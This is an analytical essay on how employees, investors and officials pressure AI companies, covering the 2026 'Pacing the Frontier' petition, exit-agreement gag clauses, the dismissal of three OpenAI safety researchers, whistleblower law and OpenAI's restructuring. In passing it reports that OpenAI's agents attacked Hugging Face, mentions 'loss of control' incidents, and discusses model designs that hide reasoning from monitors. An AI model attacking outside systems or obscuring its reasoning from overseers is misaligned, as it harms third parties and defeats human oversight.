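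Coxon's departure strengthened the voice of those who stayed, at least for a few weeks, whereas Hirschman worried about departures that weaken it. Many of his colleagues already agreed with him, and after he spoke they could see that others did too and were willing to say so. If he had resigned quietly, Anthropic would have lost a critic and his colleagues would not have learned this.

That week, employees at several companies urged their executives to pause. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, quickly agreed.

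These statements were close to what the signers had asked for, but they did not commit any company to slowing down alone. Two people told the *New York Times* that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Chinese competitors were catching up. Later that month, six technology executives signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump. The commitments Reuters lists from it cover independent auditors and AI tools that hack into other systems, but not the pace of development.

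The petition's effect is also hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face attack, which frightened both employees and executives. Amodei had called for regulation well before Coxon resigned. The employees may have affected the timing and tone of his essay more than its content.

Other people who left in protest achieved more modest results. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher at OpenAI, wrote in his farewell message to colleagues that his team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Kwon dismissed this in an internal memo, according to Windows Central. At Google DeepMind, the research engineer Sofia Liguori and the senior scientist Andreas Kirsch both left in October 2026 over military work. Liguori had helped to organise the union and a demonstration outside the London office. When Google announced its Pentagon contract, she used sick leave and holiday to strike alone.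 "We should have gone on strike this year," she said afterwards, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. Google kept its military contracts, but Liguori and Kirsch did get it to change a clause in their employment contracts that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives.

Some former employees now want to help people organise before they decide to leave. Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon's resignation. It aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments", and she encouraged remaining staff to think about "how to use your leverage in staying". The DeepMind organisers hope that OpenAI and Anthropic employees in Britain will copy their union drive.

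### Which demands succeeded?

| Campaign | Known participants | Share of staff | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | About 5% | Google left Maven in 2019 and dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", at OpenAI | 93 by 28 February | About 2% | OpenAI signed, then added limits on surveillance |
| Google letter on classified work, April 2026 | Over 600 | About 0.3% | Google signed |
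| DeepMind union | Not published | Unknown | Google refused recognition; staff await a ballot |
| Leading the Future | Seven known donors to its rival | Under 1% | Brockman withheld $25 million; the group still spends heavily |
| "Pacing the Frontier", at OpenAI | 394 | Up to about 10% | Altman offered to slow down if rivals did |

A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage had always worked by "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough". One can write this as a rough inequality. Let n be the number of people whom executives expect to lose if they refuse, c the cost of replacing each one, r the damage to the company's reputation, and V the value to executives of going ahead. They should give way if

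nc + r > V

A larger campaign raises n, the number of expected resignations, only if more of its signers would leave. Seniority raises c, the cost of each resignation, publicity raises r, the cost of outside reaction, and V depends on what management wants. Suppose executives expect 20 resignations at a cost of $5 million each and no outside reaction. They would give up a $9 million contract to avoid the $100 million loss, but they would keep a $1 billion contract unless they expected more than 200 resignations.

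The number of employees who protest explains little by itself about what they win. The petition signed by the largest known share of a workforce, "Pacing the Frontier" at OpenAI, got a conditional promise, while Brockman withheld $25 million after a much smaller group objected. Numbers may help explain why Google yielded in 2018 but not in 2026, since more than six times as many people signed the 2018 petition. But Google also had far more military business to lose in 2026, and its competitors were signing similar agreements.

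The April letter failed even though more than 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior researchers backed it. Curi argues that the best researchers have enormous leverage because they are so scarce, with a few receiving pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars. That argument fits OpenAI's behaviour better than Google's. However, no public list shows who complained about Brockman's donation, so we can't tell whether famous researchers' objections counted for more than those of their colleagues.

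The evidence for publicity is better, because one person made the same complaint internally and then in public. In September 2026 Kirsch formally reported the lifetime ban on criticism to Google, and by his account nothing changed. On 21 October he posted the clause on X, and the BBC published an interview with Liguori about it the same day. Nine days later an executive told staff that Google would not enforce it against people who leave. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* reports that the company said in early November that it had removed the lifelong element for new recruits. Existing contracts stayed as they were. Publicity did not have this effect on the Pentagon contracts, which newspapers covered far more heavily.

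Management's own wishes seem to explain the outcomes best. Altman had told employees that he wanted limits on surveillance before he signed a contract that stated them poorly. Brockman's second donation was late before anyone is known to have confronted the company about it. The money was his own, so OpenAI lost nothing when he kept it. Executives who offered to slow down if their rivals did would not fall behind them. None of the 2026 campaigns made a company give up a contract that it wanted. Employees came closest to overriding management on Maven, a contract that executives had described as small.

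It would be circular to infer that executives gave up little from the fact that they made a concession, and the same problem arose with Barnard's zone of indifference. In these cases, though, some of the evidence dates from before they gave way, namely Google's $9 million figure, Altman's statement to staff and the missed date for Brockman's donation.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, is more optimistic. He says staff and public pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort behind it, partly because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing and partly because executives fear losing talent. One of his recent examples also supports the narrower conclusion. After critics attacked a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately, the company agreed to rewrite the part that would override state laws. But by Wiblin's account, the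 revision would still not let states halt dangerous training, the power he cared about most.

Six campaigns are a very small sample, and they overlap, since some people probably took part in several. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which may also have changed what their colleagues will risk. Newspapers choose which campaigns to report, and some influence goes unreported because executives avoid a dispute. Obsolete suggests that OpenAI was fairly open about the Hugging Face attack because hiding it would have turned its staff against it, and one of OpenAI's investors told Curi that AI chief executives must take safety seriously to keep their best researchers.

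Quiet failures probably outnumber these quiet successes, because an employee who raises an objection with a manager, is turned down and goes back to work leaves nothing for a reporter to find. Kirsch's complaint in September would have been one of them if he had stayed at Google.

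## How do companies limit what employees can say and do?

The lifetime ban on criticism that Andreas Kirsch exposed at Google is one of several ways an employer can suppress objections. Some penalize employees for speaking out, and others keep them from learning about problems they might raise. Lawyers and managers usually apply these restrictions without asking the board, so directors who rely on staff to warn them may not know how hard the company has made it for staff to do so.

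### The employer's tools

AI companies routinely have staff sign confidentiality agreements, and trade-secret law imposes a similar duty on people who signed nothing. Both duties continue after an employee leaves. They protect model designs and training methods, but an agreement that defines confidential information broadly can also cover evidence that a model is dangerous. Since 2016, US federal law has let people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of the law.

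A non-disparagement clause covers opinions as well as secrets. An engineer who has signed one can break it by publicly repeating criticism of the company that a newspaper has already printed.

A company can use equity to enforce such clauses without going to court. AI companies pay researchers partly in shares or similar units, which vest, or become theirs, in instalments over several years. Vested equity normally belongs to the employee for good, but the documents that govern it may let the company cancel it or buy it back. An unlisted company can also leave someone out of its tender offers, the organised share purchases in which employees sell their equity for cash. That person then keeps the shares but can't easily sell them.

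Companies can limit what staff know as well as what they say. For years, anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Closing off such access makes theft harder but leaves fewer people able to notice a danger.

Dismissal is the harshest tool. In California, as in most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal. If other employees don't know what conduct led to a dismissal, the cautious ones will avoid anything that might have led to it, including things the company would have allowed.

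### The exit agreements of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time AI matches human abilities. OpenAI wanted him to promise never to disparage it. He put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

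On 17 May, Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI's exit papers forbade departing employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

Altman wrote on X the next day that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in the documents and he had not known about it. Piper then obtained more of the papers. The founding documents of the company that held employees' equity, which Altman had signed in April 2023, gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel that equity or block its sale. Termination letters gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity, though in two cases the agreement expired after seven days. When one departing employee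 hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped talking about cancelling his equity and instead said it could prevent him from selling it. Altman may have signed the founding documents without reading those clauses, but the threat was clearly more than a drafting mistake.

OpenAI backed down within days. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their non-disparagement promises, except where the promise was mutual, and said it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers. Their confidentiality duties stayed in force. Kokotajlo could keep the equity he had expected to lose.

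A threat can work without being carried out, as the OpenAI staff's threat to leave did in 2023, so Altman's point that the company never took anyone's equity is a weak defence. Suppose a departing employee with $2 million of equity thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of losing it if she refuses to sign the agreement. Refusing then has an expected cost of $200,000, while the threat costs the company nothing. Secrecy made the threat stronger, because people who could not mention the agreement could not find out how many others had refused it, and so lacked what Michael Chwe calls common knowledge.

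In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also included non-disparagement clauses. He said the company was removing them and would not enforce them against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. The same month, five senators led by Brian Schatz asked Altman about OpenAI's employee agreements after anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (Whistleblower Network News, *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers From OpenAI*).

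### The right to warn

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. AI companies, they wrote in a passage quoted by Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They asked the companies for four commitments:

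- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish critics by interfering with their vested equity
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise concerns in public if they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

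By then, OpenAI had conceded much of what the signers wanted on criticism. Their request about confidential information is harder for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when other channels had failed. The signers tried to limit this discretion by agreeing that employees should first use their company's anonymous channel if it had an adequate one. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, but a company hotline is not the same as a route to regulators and outside experts.

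### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October 2026. All three had worked on keeping AI systems' reasoning visible. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering, and people can read these steps to check for misbehaviour.

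The fullest account of what led to the dismissals is a *Wall Street Journal* report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, AI workers were discussing new model designs that would write down less of the models' reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised the conversation with Greenblatt.

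Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had allowed to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September *The Information* reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI started looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. They and Greenblatt deny leaking anything to the press.

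Korbak, Wang and Balesni have each described the reason OpenAI gave for firing them. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports what Korbak and Wang said, and *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026) quotes Balesni.

| Researcher | Reason given, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
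| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT staff to remove it |

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory groups. They wrote that the company had developed its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". They argued that if people could now lose their jobs for conduct that was normal a month earlier, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed. They urged the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, avoid designs that make models harder to monitor, and adopt written rules on how employees may work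 with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They would not go into detail, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. They agreed with the letter on monitoring and outside assessors.

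A spokeswoman later told the *Journal* that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself. OpenAI has still not identified the rules or the sensitive information, or said what each of the three did with it. The deleted messages might have shown whether the company's suspicions were right, but they may now be unrecoverable.

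### Retaliation or a leak inquiry?

In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and that he believes the company fired him for it. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They say they received no written explanation, and OpenAI has since said little about the reasons they reported. Both facts count in their favour.

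However, hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, so the company does not seem to fire people for criticism alone. How outspoken these three were is also weak evidence, because Korbak and Balesni worked closely with outsiders. That gave them more chances than most of their colleagues to break a rule about outside contact, whether or not anyone wanted to punish them. Even Balesni said part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A clumsy leak inquiry would fit the public facts about as well as deliberate retaliation.

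Outsiders have struggled to judge similar disputes. OpenAI dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks, but it was unclear what they were accused of leaking, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

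AI companies have good reasons to guard their information. On 13 October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. Current and former staff had complained for years that foreign governments could obtain OpenAI's secrets fairly easily. An honest researcher can also misjudge which details would help a competitor, and a confidentiality rule protects little if each employee decides what it covers. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", but still tells its employees not to share model architectures with them.

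This is a strong argument for having rules, but it does not show that the three researchers broke any. Both sides want clear rules on outside contact but disagree about whether OpenAI had them in September. A dated policy on Signal, or on contact with METR's contractors, would resolve much of that disagreement, and OpenAI could publish it without revealing anything about the individuals.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The lawmakers also wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. They set a deadline of 13 November, but no reply seems to have become public.

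The researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissals to shut out METR has not come true so far. In November the company signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Apollo may not publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

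Restrictions of this kind stop assessors from publishing rumours, but they matter less if employees won't talk. Wang worries that her former colleagues "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Korbak says some of them have told him they are afraid. OpenAI's current staff have said almost nothing in public about the dismissals, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Their silence could reflect fear, agreement with the company or ordinary discretion. More may emerge in court. California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general calls a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, and a judge can order the company to hand over documents.

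### What does the law protect?

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that someone has broken the law. These laws were little use to the signers of the "Right to Warn" letter, because most of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law. A company may, without violating any statute, build a model that its own researchers consider dangerous.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act itself. It also forbids contracts that would prevent such reports. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Employees may report to the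 state attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell their directors every quarter what employees have reported through it.

The act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work may have no protection under it. According to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted.

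A bill before the U.S. Senate, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would protect far more people, including all current and former employees and contractors. It would cover violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and any failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Nobody could sign these rights away in a contract. Its sponsors say restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage people from going to the government (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

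An employee who won a case under the bill would get her job back, along with twice her lost pay, interest and damages. She would first complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided within 180 days.

Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove that a dismissal was retaliation. Both SB 53 and the federal bill would make this easier by requiring the employee to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. In a dispute like the one at OpenAI, this burden would put pressure on the company to produce the findings it has kept private.

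Neither text would have protected everything that Korbak, Balesni and Wang did. Their warnings to superiors might qualify for protection, although a general worry that models are becoming harder to monitor may not be specific enough. Sharing information with METR or Greenblatt would not have been protected, because neither text lists outside auditors among the people an employee may safely report to. Both also leave out journalists and the public, so Kokotajlo would still have had no protection for criticising OpenAI in public.

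The federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers has made little progress. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, introduced it in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties, but it was sent to a different committee, the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Senate record). In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). Democrats won both houses in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Unless the outgoing Congress passes the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

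## How do shareholders change a charter without controlling the board?

The equity that OpenAI once threatened to cancel also makes its employees part-owners with a financial interest in what the board decides. Until October 2025, they held profit participation units instead of ordinary stock. These units gave them a share of the for-profit company's future profits. In 2023, OpenAI reportedly capped a unit's growth at ten times its original value and barred new employees from selling any in their first two years. The units did not trade on any exchange, so employees could sell them only through a tender offer.

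### What employees could lose in November 2023

Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI was negotiating such a sale in October 2023 at a valuation of $86 billion. Investors led by Thrive Capital planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, according to The Information. The full amount would come to about $1.3 million for each of the 770 employees, although some sellers were former employees or other investors. Shontell wrote that the offer was due to end at the beginning of December.

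*OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reports that by the day after the board dismissed Altman, three former employees who had planned to sell shares no longer expected the sale to happen, or at least not at that price.

The table shows how an employee might have fared if she held units worth $2 million at the $86 billion valuation and could sell them all. The third case uses $29 billion, roughly OpenAI's valuation in early 2023.

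| What happens | Valuation | What she has | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sale goes ahead | $86 billion | $2 million in cash | None |
| Investors halve the price | $43 billion | $1 million in cash | $1 million |
| No sale, and the old valuation returns | $29 billion | $0.67 million on paper | $1.33 million |
| The company collapses | Nothing | Nothing | $2 million |

If she thought the last three cases had chances of 30%, 40% and 30% without Altman, she would expect to lose about $1.4 million. That is a strong reason to want him back, but a much weaker one to sign a letter. If her signature raised the chance of his return by one in a thousand, it was worth about $1,400 to her. She would also benefit from her colleagues' signatures whether she signed or not, so a purely selfish employee might have left the signing to others. But money could still have helped the letter spread, because few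 people with units to sell had a financial reason to argue against it.

The sum at stake doesn't establish whether employees signed out of self-interest or loyalty, since an employee who admired Altman and cared nothing for money would have signed too. People with similar sums at stake also behave differently. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk so that he could keep criticising OpenAI.

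The crisis delayed the share sale but did not lower the price. The sale resumed within about a day of Altman's return, and OpenAI completed it in February 2024 at the original $86 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

Later sales were much larger. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of stock at a valuation of $500 billion. The $2 million of units in the example would have been worth about $11.6 million at that price, before allowing for any new shares the company issued in between.

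Augment, a marketplace for private companies' shares, reports in *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* that Anthropic let its employees sell shares in April 2026 at a reported valuation of $350 billion, and that they offered fewer than buyers wanted. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion the following month, so the employees who kept their shares did well. Threatening to exclude employees from a tender offer gives a company less power over those who would rather keep their shares.

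### How investors press a board they don't elect

Outside investors in a start-up usually hold preferred shares, and the certificate of incorporation lists acts for which the board needs their consent, such as selling the company or issuing shares that rank above theirs. When the board wants to do something on the list, the investors can ask for a concession in return for their consent, although the veto does not let them choose a policy themselves.

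Investors who want to change a charter can promise money in instalments and make the later ones conditional on the change. The board then has to make the change to get the rest of the money. A veto doesn't help if the board wants to leave the charter as it is, because a veto can only block changes.

Investors can also threaten to sue, as some OpenAI investors considered doing in November 2023. They would have had a difficult case, because OpenAI had warned them that its duty to its mission came before any duty to make a profit, and that it would be wise to think of an investment as something like a donation.

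Shareholders' simplest tool is to refuse to buy shares in the next funding round. Unlike employees threatening to leave, investors don't have to organise to have influence. If enough of them dislike the same clause in a charter, each can decline separately and the company will run short of money. Their refusal matters more when the company needs more money. In 2019 OpenAI thought it would have to raise about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. By May 2025 Altman was writing that the company needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions.

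Investors have less bargaining power when they compete with one another to fund a company. Musk and his company xAI allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI restricted its investors from backing competitors, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a legal commentary in Chinese. If that is true, OpenAI had enough willing investors to set conditions of its own.

### Money tied to a new structure

Under the structure OpenAI adopted in 2019, the nonprofit managed the for-profit company and investors' returns were capped. Profits above 100 times an investor's original stake would go to the nonprofit, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. Investors would also gain nothing from AGI, the company's main goal, because of how OpenAI would license it, according to Fortune (2024).

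In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. News reports at the time said the investors could ask for their money back if the company did not convert to a conventional for-profit structure within two years.

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, attached a condition to a larger investment in OpenAI. It agreed on 31 March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion and planned to pass $10 billion of that to co-investors, according to SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI received the first $10 billion in April. The second payment was to be up to $30 billion, but only $10 billion if OpenAI did not meet "certain conditions", according to an annual report by SoftBank Group (2025). According to press accounts, the main condition was that OpenAI finish restructuring by the end of 2025. The board could still keep the old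 structure, but OpenAI might then receive $20 billion less.

It is unclear how much of this pressure came from investors. OpenAI's executives negotiated both deals, and people who already want a change can strengthen their position by signing a contract that makes it expensive to keep the existing structure. Employees also stood to gain, since the old structure limited their returns too.

OpenAI (2024) published its first restructuring plan on 27 December 2024, in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*. It wrote that investors wanted to back the company but "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Under the plan, a new public benefit corporation would run and control the business. The nonprofit would receive shares in the corporation and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI also complained that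 its existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people who would finance the mission, a limit the founders had intended.

Former employees objected at once to OpenAI's plan to adopt a "public benefit" model. Miles Brundage, who had led the company's work on AI policy, saw "red flags" and asked how it would distribute voting rights, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that a rich nonprofit busy with its own projects would leave the business free to become a "normal company". In spring 2025, Not For Private Gain, a coalition that included former OpenAI employees and legal scholars, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware asking them to stop the plan. California charities also pressed the state's attorney general to protect the nonprofit's assets.

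### The attorneys general step in

Critics of the plan could not vote against it, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California had legal rights over it. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, and OpenAI's mission names "all of humanity" as its beneficiaries, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, within days of the funding round. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

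On 5 May 2025 the board dropped the central part of its plan and decided that the nonprofit would keep control of the company. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. In the same announcement, Altman told employees that the company would still abandon its capped-profit structure. He wrote that the structure had made sense when a single company might dominate AGI, but not when there were many AGI companies.

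The attorneys general could have asked a court to block the restructuring, but they never had to sue. The investors' deadline probably made the threat of a lawsuit more serious for OpenAI, because even a case the company expected to win could have lasted beyond the end of 2025. If OpenAI saw a one-in-four chance of such a delay, and would lose $20 billion as a result, the expected loss was $5 billion. The deadline that investors had used to press the board may therefore have helped the officials too.

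Bonta also stood to lose if OpenAI left California. The first term of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI keeps the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the company in the state, and the preamble emphasizes the jobs OpenAI brings there.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general had obtained by late October. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot sit on the board.

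California's agreement provides for regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders, and any dispute over the agreement goes to a court in San Francisco. OpenAI must give the state 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's control or mission. The state can hire experts to examine the change at the Foundation's expense. But the agreement doesn't let the state veto the change, so the state would have to use its ordinary legal powers to stop it.

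Some of the concessions are weaker than they look. One of Delaware's conditions was that the company would follow the principles of OpenAI's 2018 mission statement, the OpenAI Charter. Those principles include a promise to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI, and to help it instead. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise is missing from the certificate of incorporation, where it would have to appear to bind the company. California requires only that the company publish the Charter.

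### What did investors get?

The table compares the old structure with the first plan and the result, and draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's analysis.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the company | Only a shareholder's rights | Appoints all directors and must approve safety decisions |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Ordinary shares | Ordinary shares, no caps |
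| Directors' duty on safety | Mission first | Balance mission and shareholders | Mission only |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About 9% to 19%, on reported figures | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special role for the nonprofit | No special role beyond its other powers |

OpenAI's investors got nearly all the financial terms they wanted. They now own ordinary shares whose value can grow without limit. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft ended up with a stake of roughly 27% and gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing. Employees and other investors held 47%.

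Shareholders of OpenAI's for-profit company can remove its directors by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint replacements. The Foundation owns 26% of the company. If every share has one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, its supporters would need about 90% of the remaining votes, and Microsoft alone could block it. Removing a director will become easier if new share issues reduce the Foundation's stake. If the stake fell to 20%, supporters would need 83% of the remaining votes.

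The Foundation also holds the kind of vetoes that investors usually have. The company needs the Foundation's written consent to change the stated mission, sell the business or, with some exceptions, create new shares that can elect directors. These rights come with a special class of stock, Class N, and California's agreement leaves the Foundation's directors free to give that stock up. Investors who want more control could try to persuade those directors to give it up. Nearly all of them also sit on the company's board, and the agreement requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on whose interests they serve.

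It is harder to work out whether the nonprofit made a good bargain. Let V be the total profit that OpenAI will ever pay to its owners, and C the most that investors and employees could have received under the old caps. If we ignore the nonprofit's small direct stake, it would have received V − C under the old structure once V exceeded C. It now receives 0.26V, so the old terms were better for it if

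V − C > 0.26V, or V > 1.35C

Suppose the caps totaled $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received almost nothing under the caps but would receive $260 billion now. If OpenAI paid out $3 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $2 trillion under the caps but would receive only $780 billion now. OpenAI has not published the details of the caps, so nobody outside the company can calculate their actual total.

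The calculation leaves out the Foundation's warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If OpenAI becomes extremely profitable, the warrant would compensate the Foundation for some of what it gave up, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant also gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution when it decides whether a model is safe to release.

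In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the nonprofit gave up most of the profits of a company worth well over $500 billion. He compares the settlement to talking a mugger down to half your money. Taylor instead stresses that the nonprofit now has access to major resources before AGI arrives. Both points can be true, because the nonprofit traded a distant, possibly enormous claim for a smaller one it can use sooner.

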